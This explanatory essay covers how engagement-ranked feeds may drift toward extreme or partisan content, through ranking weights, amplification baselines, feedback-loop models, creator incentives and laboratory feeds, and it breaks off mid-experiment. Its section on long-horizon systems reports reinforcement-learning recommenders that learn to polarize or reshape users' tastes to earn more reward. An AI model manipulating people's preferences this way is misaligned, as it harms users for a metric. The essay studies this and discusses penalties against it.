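# Which design choices make engagement-optimizing systems drift toward extreme content

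## How engagement ranking works, and four explanations for extreme content

An engagement optimizer selects or generates content to maximize measured user reactions, such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. Familiar examples are the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Since the late 2010s, journalists and governments have worried that such systems steer people toward extreme material. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney et al., 2021) cites press articles from 2018 and 2019 that described YouTube as a radicalizer. It also cites the Christchurch Call, a pledge made after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, which committed governments to review algorithms that may drive users toward violent extremist content. The concern now extends to chat assistants, because developers can train an assistant on its users'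 approval much as a platform trains a feed on clicks.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

A large platform holds too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app, so a fast first stage gathers candidates. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) estimates their number at a few hundred. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others are posts by strangers that resemble ones the person has reacted to. Filters then remove duplicates, posts by blocked authors, and posts the person has already seen.

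Next, a model estimates the chance that this person will react to each remaining post in each of several ways. X (2026), which publishes code for its "For You" feed, lists fifteen reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

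On X, likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. A video platform may mainly predict minutes watched instead of a probability, but the logic is the same. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include LinkedIn and Pinterest staff, describes a weighted sum of this kind as the typical core of a feed. Platforms often add hundreds of further adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

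The system logs whatever the person does next. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped. The system uses this history to make its next predictions for that person, which is personalization, and the log also provides new data for retraining the model. Lum and Lazovich, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, also describe a slower way that output affects later output. What a feed displays affects whom people choose to follow, and the accounts they follow determine many of the later candidates. The feedback loop is this whole cycle from output to behaviour to data to later output.

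Companies rank posts by engagement because clicks and replies are available immediately for every post. They care about revenue and about people coming back, but neither can be used directly to choose which of three hundred posts to put first at a given moment, so engineers knowingly use engagement as a proxy. Cunningham and colleagues add that the phrase "platforms maximize engagement" can refer to four different things: a company-wide target such as daily active users, a team's target over six to twelve months, the metrics used to decide after a week or two of testing whether a change goes live, and the quantities inside the ranking formula. Strictly speaking, the ranking system's objective is the formula, including its weights. But engagement can influence ranking through both the formula and the tests, since even a formula with harmless weights must pass tests that may favour whichever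 version drew more clicks.

The weights can strongly affect which post ranks first. In a hypothetical example, two posts compete for the top of one person's feed, and the weight of a like stays at 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Hostile post | 6% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

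With equal weights, the calm post ranks slightly higher. With replies weighted at 10, the hostile post scores more than twice as high, and it ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than one and a third likes. This can happen without anyone at the company thinking about hostility. The formula has no term for it, so a reply that says "thank you" counts as much as one that says "you people disgust me". Negative weights can reverse the effect. If the hostile post also has a 1% chance of drawing a report and the calm post has none, a report penalty larger than 26 puts the calm post back on top.

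### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means greater exposure to a kind of content than a stated baseline would give. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, measured it by comparing the reach of a set of tweets on the ranked feed with its reach on a baseline feed. Reach is the number of users who encounter at least one tweet from the set. The baseline was the reverse-chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification of 0% means equal reach on both feeds, and 50% means that users of the ranked feed are 50% more likely to encounter a tweet from the set.

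In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead compare shares of the feed. They divide the share of, say, toxic posts in the ranked feed by the share in the chronological one and subtract 1. This can give different results from reach, which counts someone who sees one hostile tweet a day the same as someone who sees fifty.

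The measured amplification then depends on the baseline. If 6% of the posts in a person's ranked feed are hostile, ranking amplifies hostility by 50% compared with a chronological feed containing 4%, and by 200% compared with a random draw from the platform containing 2%. But if the person, choosing post by post, would have picked 8%, ranking reduces hostility by a quarter. Percentages also make small changes look large, since a rise from one post in a thousand to three in a thousand is a 200% amplification.

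The chronological feed is the usual baseline because many platforms offer one and it is easy to understand, but it is not neutral. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) notes that it rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and would be close to useless on YouTube or Spotify, where it would list every new upload. Morosini and colleagues point out that X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and its chronological feed does not, so comparing the two captures differences in both the pool of posts and their order.

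Lum and Lazovich raise what seems the most awkward problem, which is that earlier ranking has already shaped the list of accounts a person follows. They illustrate this with a toy simulation of a hundred accounts with identical interests. For fifty rounds, the ranking arbitrarily boosts some accounts, and users follow a few of the accounts they see. When they then measure amplification against a chronological feed, a small remaining boost shows up as *less* exposure than the baseline, because the favoured accounts had already filled the follow lists and the baseline therefore included their advantage.

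Other baselines avoid some of this but have drawbacks. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) sets its default as a uniform random draw from the content a user has agreed to see. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the rate at which a topic appeared in a new account's feed before personalization began. That suits a platform where following matters little, but it measures only what personalization adds to the starting mix.

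Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people about each tweet and built a timeline from the ones they said they valued most. They did this because engagement ranking serves revealed preferences, what people's behaviour suggests they want, and these may differ from stated preferences, what people say they want when asked. A chronological feed reflects a person's choice of accounts but not of individual posts. If the ranked feed is angrier, it may be exploiting a reflex or serving a considered taste that the person had no other way to express. Only a baseline built from stated preferences can begin to separate these two explanations, and it still depends on people reporting their tastes accurately.

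Some writers define amplification without a baseline. Whittaker and colleagues define it as the promotion of one type of content "at the expense of more moderate viewpoints". Stray and colleagues object to that wording because a screen has a limited number of slots, so showing anything comes at the expense of everything else. Such a definition makes it hard to distinguish amplifying a post from merely displaying it.

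### Extreme, partisan, outraged, toxic

Extreme content is material that is far from the political centre or that endorses violence or dehumanization. Researchers set different thresholds for what counts as extreme, and much of the research cited on "extremism" in feeds measures something else.

Partisan slant is how strongly an item favours one side. To measure it, Milli and colleagues had readers rate each political tweet from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), then ignored the sign. A news outlet can have a strong slant without being extreme, and Huszár and colleagues warn against reading their partisanship categories as a measure of extreme ideology.

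Outrage is moral anger, usually at a person or group. Morosini and colleagues' category "polarizing" comes close to this. To qualify, a post must distinguish between social groups and cast them in a moral conflict through blame, threat or claims of superiority. Toxicity concerns abusive language, and Morosini and colleagues measure it with an automatic classifier, counting any post that scores above 0.5. A courteous essay arguing that a minority should lose its citizenship is extreme but would probably pass a toxicity filter, while abuse directed at a football referee would fail the filter even though it isn't political.

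A change in users' attitudes is different from a change in the posts they see, since someone can scroll past a hundred extreme videos and be unmoved or repelled. Milli and colleagues ask readers how they feel about their political opponents after each tweet. This measures attitudes more directly than counting posts does, but a feeling reported seconds after reading doesn't show that readers' convictions have changed.

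### Four explanations and what each predicts

If ranked feeds do carry more extreme content than some baseline, at least four parts of the system could be responsible. In principle, researchers can tell them apart by changing one and holding the others fixed. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) build a model of Twitter for this kind of test. Five of its parameters govern what users see, a sixth governs how readily they retweet it, and the volume of posts from politicians and news outlets is an external input. A researcher can therefore change the feed without changing the users, or the reverse. Real platforms rarely allow such a clean separation, but imagining it makes the competing explanations precise.

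**The objective.** This explanation attributes extreme content to the weights the ranking system gives each type of engagement. If a platform cut the weight on replies from 10 to 1 and kept the same people, posts and predictions, the calm post would return to the top that day. Raising the weight again would bring back the hostile one. If the objective matters little, reweighting will only replace one extreme post with another. Platforms often change their weights, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and these changes provide natural tests. The weights have at times been lopsided, as when Facebook counted a reshare as thirty likes.

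**The feedback loop.** In this explanation, exposure to extreme content builds up over time. Suppose the person in the example replies to the hostile post. The model raises its estimate of a reply to similar posts from 4% to 6%, and their score rises from 0.46 to 0.66 even though the weights haven't changed. The person then sees more such posts and has more chances to reply. If this is the main cause, a new account should start near the baseline and drift away from it with use. Freezing the person's profile, so that new behaviour no longer affects the ranking, should stop the drift and leave exposure at its current level.

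However, a rising curve could mean either that the system is changing the person's tastes or that it is gradually estimating their existing tastes more accurately. Freezing the profile would stop the rise in either case, so distinguishing the two requires a measure of the person's tastes from outside the feed.

**Community voting.** A platform can rank posts by up and down votes, or let reposts spread them, without predicting anything about individual users. If a hostile post on a forum gets 30 upvotes and 5 downvotes, and a calm one gets 12 upvotes and no downvotes, the hostile post ranks higher for every visitor, with a net score of 25 to 12. The same post might sink in a forum with different members. If this explanation is right, the amount of extreme content will depend on who votes, and switching off personalization will not change it. Changing how votes count should matter a good deal.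 Bridging-based ranking, for example, favours content approved by people who usually disagree. Reposts also make a chronological feed harder to use as a baseline, because a feed in strict time order still includes whatever the followed accounts reposted.

**User supply and demand.** People produce extreme material, and some people want it, before any algorithm ranks it. Whittaker and colleagues credit the political scientists Munger and Phillips with setting this view against the popular theory that YouTube's algorithm radicalizes its viewers. If this view is right, changing the ranking rule will change little, because those who want such material will reach it through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. Exposure should be concentrated among people who already held extreme views or went looking for them, and reducing it would take a smaller supply or less demand.

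These explanations make competing predictions, but more than one can be true of the same feed. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, assume that content producers respond strategically to the weights. On that assumption, a heavy weight on replies reorders existing posts and also encourages writers to provoke. The larger supply of provocative posts then draws more replies, which are logged as evidence of what users like. A two-week test of new weights would catch the reordering but miss most of these later effects. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, say that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt, so they want every measure of amplification to state the period it covers.

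Narayanan warns against blaming either the algorithm or human nature for what the two produce jointly, and the arithmetic supports him. The hostile post wins when replies are weighted at 10 and loses when they are weighted at 1. It also loses, by 0.16 to 0.20, if the weight stays at 10 but this person's chance of replying to it falls from 4% to 1%. Because either change alone removes the whole effect, we can't sensibly assign one percentage of the blame to the ranking and the rest to the user.

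## Mathematical models of the objective, the loop and the supply of content

Mathematical models can show what effect the objective, the feedback loop or the creators could have alone, which is rarely possible on live platforms. But each result depends on an assumption about how people behave, and some of the best-known results weaken or reverse when that assumption changes.

### Interest that grows with exposure

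De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a very simple model of the loop. They work in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that react to their own output. A person's opinion x lies between 0 and 1. At each step the system displays an item with stance r, and the opinion moves a fraction α of the way toward it:

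new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The system shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. Suppose α is 0.1 and two people start almost in agreement, at 0.55 and 0.45. After ten items they are at about 0.84 and 0.16, and after thirty at about 0.98 and 0.02. The objective and the stock of content stay the same throughout.

The result requires that opinions move toward whatever is on the screen and that the system show only the two ends of the scale. If the system instead matched each person's exact opinion, so that r always equalled x, nobody's opinion would move. Some of the extremity therefore comes from the limited range of content on offer. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, make a similar point with a richer simulation, in which people can like, dislike or ignore an item and vary how long they watch it. Opinions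 changed little when the content covered many different stances. When only a few stances were available, adding neutral content reduced polarization. They contrast this with an earlier model by Rossi and colleagues, which offered one user two articles at opposite extremes and produced radicalization.

People may also resist the content's pull. Davidson and Ye describe a well-tested model of opinion change, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people stay attached to their initial views. If this attachment is as strong as the pull of the content, the person who began at 0.55 settles at about 0.78.

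Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask when the drift goes on for ever. They track a person's interest μ in an item, which can be any number, and call it degenerate if it eventually gets arbitrarily far from where it started. In their linear version, each showing changes the interest like this:

new μ = (1 + k) × μ + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system displays the item. If k is above 0, interest almost always grows exponentially. With k = 0.1, b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, it reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth ever more widely, which seems unlikely in a real person. A positive k therefore describes someone whose interest grows faster the more interested they become, while a slightly negative k describes someone who gets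 bored and returns to their usual level.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that allows for chance. Roughly, if interest always has some probability of rising when it is high and of falling when it is low, and the system never stops displaying the item, then interest will at some point pass any bound. It may still come back, since interest that moved up or down by coin flips would satisfy the condition. To prove that interest never returns, they need a stronger condition, a steady outward push that doesn't fade as interest becomes extreme.

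Their theorems treat each item separately and leave out how a system learns from one item about another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add that step. Their recommender uses matrix factorization, a standard technique that gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and predicts a like from how well the two lists match. They then assume that people lean a little further than the system expects:

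true chance of a like = predicted chance + γ × (a push in the direction of the prediction)

The push is positive for items the system predicts the person will like and negative for the rest, and it fades once an opinion is firm. The parameter γ is the person's sensitivity. With γ = 0.5, the formula implies that when the system predicts a 60% chance that a person will like an item, the true chance is about 76%. The system then raises its prediction, but when the prediction reaches 76%, the true chance is about 85%.

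Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items are varied enough to cover every dimension of taste, the list of numbers representing the user's preferences grows in magnitude at every step. The system can settle only if the user has no preferences at all, and the slightest preference moves it away from that state. In their simulations, the items separate into two groups, with the probability of a like approaching 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

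The proof depends on the person having no independent taste, since the equation defines what they like in terms of the system's existing estimates. If γ is zero, the predictions are correct and nothing changes. The estimates would converge to people's tastes if those tastes were fixed.

The definitions above apply to interest in any subject, so a person whose interest in gardening grows without limit satisfies all of them. To get from runaway interest to political extremity, we must also assume that extreme material strengthens interest faster than other material does, or that the people in question already lean toward extreme views.

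The loop can also reduce how often extreme content is recommended. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulates a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed, on a platform where the more extreme a topic is, the fewer people value it. Users choose from the suggestions according to their tastes. Most skip the extreme items, so the log mostly records other choices, and the system can end up recommending extreme material less. Unlike in the models above, tastes stay fixed and users choose what to consume.

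A feedback loop also doesn't have to narrow what each person sees. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated online shopping using Amazon purchase records from 2,191 customers, periodically retraining the recommender on the simulated purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while demand across all customers became concentrated on fewer popular ones. Shopping is very different from politics, but this result is a reason not to treat "feedback loop" and "filter bubble" as the same thing.

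### When added variety stops the drift

One remedy is to vary what people see. De Pasquale and colleagues let the system display a random stance with probability ε and the matching extreme otherwise. For someone above the midpoint, the average displayed stance is then 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.2, that person's opinion fluctuates around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, while the opinion of someone below the midpoint fluctuates around 0.1. This keeps opinions away from the extremes, but most of the gap between the two people remains until a run of contrary items moves one of them across the midpoint.

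They also simulated 100 users over 30 steps, repeated this 200 times, and found that more variety lowered both polarization and engagement. Engagement fell because they assume it is proportional to x × r. This is an odd measure for people below the midpoint, because it assigns no engagement to the r = 0 items that the system shows them. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, that people sometimes engage with things that enrage them. A model of outrage needs a different rule for how opinions change, because if anger drove clicks, an engagement optimizer would show users their opponents' content, and under the current rule the users would gradually come to agree with their opponents.

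Careful ranking may work better than random variety. A system can guarantee each viewpoint a minimum share of a person's attention, giving more weight to higher positions in the ranking, and then choose the items for each viewpoint that suit the person best in other respects.

Jiang and colleagues tested variety in a harsher setting, where a user's interest in any item always becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it. A simulated user saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. Each click shifted the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and each failure to click shifted it by the same amount in the other direction. They compared random selection with a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly and with two standard learning algorithms that try out items whose appeal is uncertain. Random selection still produced extreme interests, but more slowly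 than the others. With the other three, the items shown and the user's strongest interests both soon narrowed to about five.

Adding a little noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge made the drift worse. The noise led it to show items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items it had originally ranked highest, and it then kept showing them. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

A steady supply of new items could stop runaway interests altogether, because the system can then avoid showing any one item for ever. Random selection and the more exploratory of the two learning algorithms stopped producing runaway interests when the pool grew with the square root of time. The other learning algorithm needed the pool to grow by five items a step, as many as it displayed. The recommender with perfect knowledge produced runaway interests at every growth rate tested, because it didn't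 use the new items. A large catalogue is therefore no protection if the system doesn't use it. Adding items also seems a weaker remedy in practice, because Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category. A platform gets new videos every second, but if partisan commentary in general strengthens interest, another partisan video doesn't count as a new item.

Kalimeris and colleagues tried slowing the system's response instead. When each new like had a progressively smaller effect on the user's profile, recommendations stayed more diverse for longer. They judged this impractical to test on a live system and ran a cruder experiment on a Facebook video recommender. It covered people for whom borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules permit, had averaged more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000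 of these people and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this material than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that such measures need not reduce engagement. But the experiment doesn't test the theory of drifting tastes, because demoting unwelcome videos would have the same effect on people whose tastes had never changed.

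### When more engagement means a worse time

A system can serve people badly even if it never changes them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, suppose that each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if it finds the item appealing, moves straight on to the next one. The reflective self gets to decide whether to leave only when the impulsive self is uninterested. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly what will happen if it does. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

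Three numbers describe the content. Its average value per item is v, against W for whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self carries on regardless with probability p, which they call "moreishness", as with a bowl of crisps. The expected session then has two parts, the items the person wanted and the ones they drifted into:

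items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. The example below makes content more moreish and holds everything else fixed, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
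| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness increases, engagement rises steadily while the benefit falls, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement is the content that leaves the user with no benefit. If the company instead improves its content so that people want fifteen items rather than ten, the session again lasts fifteen items, but the benefit rises to 7.5. The company can't tell these two cases apart from session lengths alone, even though in the model it cares only about its users' welfare.

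Engagement and benefit can diverge even without an impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, then either it is more moreish or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In their model, maximizing engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A company could check for problems by surveying people after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Field experiments have since measured the gap between what people click on and what they say they want.

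The model doesn't include politics. It leads to extreme content only if extreme content is unusually moreish, which can't be determined from the mathematics. The outcome also depends on how well users can foresee a bad session. People who misjudge how long they will stay, or who need the app for messages from their family, may not quit at the point shown in the table.

### Who does the sharing

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, connect the objective directly to political extremity. Their users want to learn about some unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with a belief, and each news item contains a signal. Both are scattered around the truth in a bell curve. Users tend to click on items from their own side and on items near the top of the list. After reading, they may "highlight" an item, which stands for liking or sharing it.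 The platform then ranks items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The parameter η is the weight on highlights, similar to the reply weight that ranked the hostile post above the calm one. Users highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own belief. The key assumption is that people further from the middle are more likely to highlight at all. In the simplest form of the equation, the probability that a person is the highlighting type is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

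When η is zero, the items people click on cluster around the truth. As η rises, each item's share of clicks becomes roughly proportional to

(number of such items) × (1 + η × highlights it can expect)

Items gain if their audience is inclined to share, and the single peak of clicks in the middle gradually splits into two, one on each side. Engagement, polarization and distance from the truth increase together. Because other users see the reordered list, the sharers affect what everyone reads. Germano and colleagues therefore propose a tax on each highlight to reduce the platform's incentive to reward highlights. They also show that personalization, which they model as giving less weight to clicks and highlights from the other side, further increases polarization but leaves the average distance from the truth unchanged.

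Items gain the most when their readers are both numerous and keen to share. In the simplest version of the equation, the expected number of highlights peaks for items about 1.2 standard deviations from the centre. Roughly one user in nine is further out than that on each side. Almost all users three standard deviations out would share, but there are so few of them that the most extreme items do worse as η rises. The mechanism therefore favours committed partisans over the fringe, which fits "partisan slant" better than the stricter meaning of extreme content.

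If everyone were equally likely to share, the same formula would favour the centre, because that is where most people are. Weighting shares more heavily would then make the feed more moderate. The direction of the effect therefore depends on who shares, not on the ranking rule. Germano and colleagues cite good evidence for their assumption. A study of over ten million American Facebook users found that shares of political and other hard news were concentrated at both ideological ends, while shares of sport and entertainment were not. Researchers have also tested the mechanism on human participants using a laboratory feed.

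The link between extremity and falsehood is weaker. In the main version of the model, the truth is near the midpoint between the two camps, so moving away from the middle means moving away from the truth. This doesn't follow if one camp is right.

### The next click and the next thousand

A short-horizon system, often called myopic, chooses the item most likely to get a reaction now. A long-horizon system chooses a sequence of items to get as many reactions as possible over weeks or months, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The difference matters when people's tastes respond to what they see, because a long-horizon system may then get more reactions later by changing those tastes.

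Suppose someone clicks on balanced news half the time and on partisan news 40% of the time. Each partisan item they see raises their chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. A myopic system always shows balanced news and gets an average of ten clicks from twenty items. A system that plans for all twenty items shows only partisan news. It gets fewer clicks than the myopic system on the first two items, catches up after five, and finishes with an average of 14.2. By then the person, who initially preferred balanced news, prefers partisan news.

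Jiang and colleagues' simulation compared a recommender that always displayed the items with the highest current interest with one that displayed the items whose appeal would grow fastest. The second maximized long-run clicks and drove interests to extremes much faster than any other recommender they tried. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reaches a related conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, people's tastes move toward content they see and like, and away from content they see and dislike. A policy can then earn high rewards by bringing a person's tastes into line with whatever it shows them, while learning very little about that person.

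In both cases the designers gave the recommender its strategy or derived it mathematically. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh showed that a program can find such a strategy by itself. In their simulation of political recommendations, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users early because this made its later recommendations succeed more reliably.

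Myopia removes the reward for changing people, but it doesn't prevent the change. If the person in the example had started with a 52% chance of clicking on partisan news, the myopic system would have displayed it from the first item and produced the same convert by accident. The system in De Pasquale and colleagues' opinion model does no planning either, and it sends everyone to 0 or 1. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes this argument against relying on short horizons, and proposes instead to build capable systems that explicitly avoid undesirable shifts. In outline, the objective becomes

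total engagement − ν × (distance between the tastes this policy would produce and a safe baseline)

In the example, the long plan gains 4.2 clicks by moving the person's taste for partisan news 40 points. A penalty of more than about 0.105 clicks per point of movement would make balanced news the better plan.

The last term is difficult to specify because someone has to predict how people would change under an untried policy and decide which changes are acceptable. In a fuller version of the work, published in 2022, Carroll and colleagues train a model on past interactions to make the prediction. One baseline they suggest is how people's tastes would develop without interference from the recommender. In their simulations, recommenders with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. But this kind of baseline also penalizes the system for introducing someone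 to a new interest such as chess, and the penalty can't account for types of change that the predictive model misses.

The argument fails if exposure doesn't change tastes, because a long-horizon system can then gain only by learning those tastes sooner. It also matters less if nobody uses such systems, and De Pasquale and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental. But even without such a recommender, a team with a long-run target for return visits could end up keeping a formula that changes people's tastes.

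### Creators who answer to the ranking

Most of these models fix the stock of content in advance, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators move toward formats and topics with a record of high engagement, for instance because the material is emotionally charged or sensational. Early success also leads to promotion, which leads to more success.

These incentives can also encourage creators to invest in quality. Suppose engagement with an article equals its quality plus its clickbait, and readers tolerate clickbait only as long as it doesn't exceed the quality. If adding clickbait takes no effort, a creator with quality 1 adds 1 unit of it and gets engagement of 2, while a creator with quality 3 adds 3 and gets 6. The best articles then carry the most clickbait. Each extra unit of quality adds two units of engagement, because it lets the creator add another unit of clickbait. If the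 platform deters creators from using any clickbait, an extra unit of quality adds only one unit of engagement, so they have less reason to invest in it.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier analyse a full game of this kind, in which creators compete for engagement. They find the same positive correlation between quality and tricks, and confirm it in a Twitter dataset. They also prove that the average quality people consume can fall as tricks become more costly for creators. Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and it produces less actual engagement than ranking by quality because creators adapt to each rule.

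These conclusions hold only if readers can leave a bad article. If readers recognize clickbait only after clicking, and engagement is measured by clicks, a creator can leave out quality altogether. The conclusions also extend to extreme content only where provocation works as clickbait does, by attracting reactions that readers would rather not have given.

Directly cutting the supply of problematic content may achieve less than hoped. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated a platform with 100,000 items, 1% of them problematic, and users whose initial tastes already pointed toward that 1%. Even when they cut the problematic share to 0.1%, the system became more likely to recommend such an item the longer these users used it. It reached the problematic items through ordinary items that resembled them. The result depends on users who were interested from the start, so it concerns how efficiently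 a recommender finds a willing audience, not whether it can create one.

### Direction without size

In mathematical models, the objective, the loop and the supply of content can each push content or tastes toward an extreme on their own. The direction depends on whether a person's liking for content reinforces itself or fades, in the case of the loop, and on whether people with strong views share more than others, when the objective gives weight to shares.

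These models do not establish how large the effects are on a real platform. In the opinion model, a person who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after ten items if α = 0.1 and after about 1,050 items if α = 0.001. Either value eventually leads to the same extreme, but over months of real use, news events and conversations with friends could easily outweigh the slower drift. De Pasquale and colleagues chose their equation to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate α from any platform's data. It is also hard to see how anyone could estimate it from a platform's logs alone. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a person's interests are hidden, so researchers need a proxy for them. Clicks are the obvious candidate, but the ranking has already influenced them.

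## Simulated platforms and laboratory feeds

In a laboratory, researchers can avoid part of this problem by recording what people choose from a randomly ordered list before letting clicks affect the order. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues did this with a small news site in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). When the ranking was personalized and rewarded likes and shares, readers clicked on more partisan news. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), however, Larooij and Törnberg filled a simulated platform with language-model agents and found that the more partisan agents gained extra influence even when the feed didn't rank posts by engagement. If both results hold, engagement ranking can be enough to amplify partisan voices but isn't necessary.

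### A news list that readers reorder

Participants in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiments first place their own view of a topic on a five-point scale from strongly left to strongly right. They then see ten headlines about the same event, two from each of five political positions, and must click on one. After the article opens, they say whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither. Liking or sharing counts as a "highlight", as in the model by Germano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study.

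The system keeps separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers, and puts the most popular item at the top of each. Every click adds to the item's popularity:

| | On the list of the reader's own group | On the other groups' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Click and highlight | 1 + η | (1 − λ) × (1 + η) |

Here η again sets the reward for highlights, and λ is the degree of personalization. The three lists are the same when λ is 0, and each depends only on its own group when λ is 1.

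Suppose that only two items compete and that λ is 0. Of 100 readers, 55 click on the centrist item and 35% of them highlight it. The other 45 click on the extreme item, and 50% of them highlight it. On average, the centrist item gets 19.25 highlights and the extreme one 22.5:

centrist item = 55 + 19.25 × η

extreme item = 45 + 22.5 × η

At η = 0 the centrist item leads 55 to 45, and at η = 100 the extreme item leads 2,295 to 1,980. The extreme item overtakes the centrist one when η reaches about 3.1. Raising η further makes no difference to these readers, because only the order of the items matters. No reward is large enough to lift an item with too few readers. If the centrist item drew 60 clicks and the extreme one 40, the centrist item would get 21 highlights and the extreme one 20, so the centrist item would stay ahead at every η.

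Personalization can have the same effect without any reward for highlights. Say 50 of the 100 readers lean right, 50 lean left, and the extreme item comes from a right-wing outlet. Right-leaning readers give it 30 clicks and the centrist item 20, while left-leaning readers give it 15 and the centrist item 35. The extreme item still gets 45 clicks in total and the centrist item 55, so the centrist item tops a shared list. On the right-leaning readers' own list, the two items tie at λ = 0.5, and the extreme item leads 30 to 20 at λ = 1.

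### How people behaved, and what the ranking did with it

To find realistic values for such numbers, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents in May and June 2025. Each saw randomly ordered lists of items about gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants were 1.09 times as likely to click on an item as on the one below it, which makes the top item in a list of ten a little over twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. Participants at either extreme chose items matching their position about one and a half times as often as chance would predict, and centrists did so about twice as often.

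Readers with the strongest views were also the most active. After clicking on an article, about 50% of those on the extreme left and 47% of those on the extreme right highlighted it, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. These positions are on single topics, and many people who called themselves moderate in general put themselves at an extreme on one of the four topics. The active minority therefore includes people who feel strongly about vaccines, for example, but little else.

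D'Ignazi and colleagues then simulated 250 readers arriving one after another, with 1,000 runs for each combination of η (from 0 to 100) and λ (from 0 to 1). They measured "extremism" as the average distance of the clicked items from the centre, and "polarization" as the gap between the average items clicked by right-leaning and left-leaning readers. Both measures rose steadily as either η or λ increased. Full personalization alone produced more polarization than the full highlight reward alone on every topic. It also produced more extremism on immigration and climate change, and about the same amount on the other two topics.

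The test with human readers used 1,534 people and 24 rankings, which the study calls trajectories, one for each combination of two settings, four topics and three repetitions. About 250 people used each ranking in turn, and their reactions determined what the next person saw. One setting counted only clicks and did not personalize the list (λ = 0, η = 0). The other had full personalization and a large highlight reward (λ = 1, η = 100).
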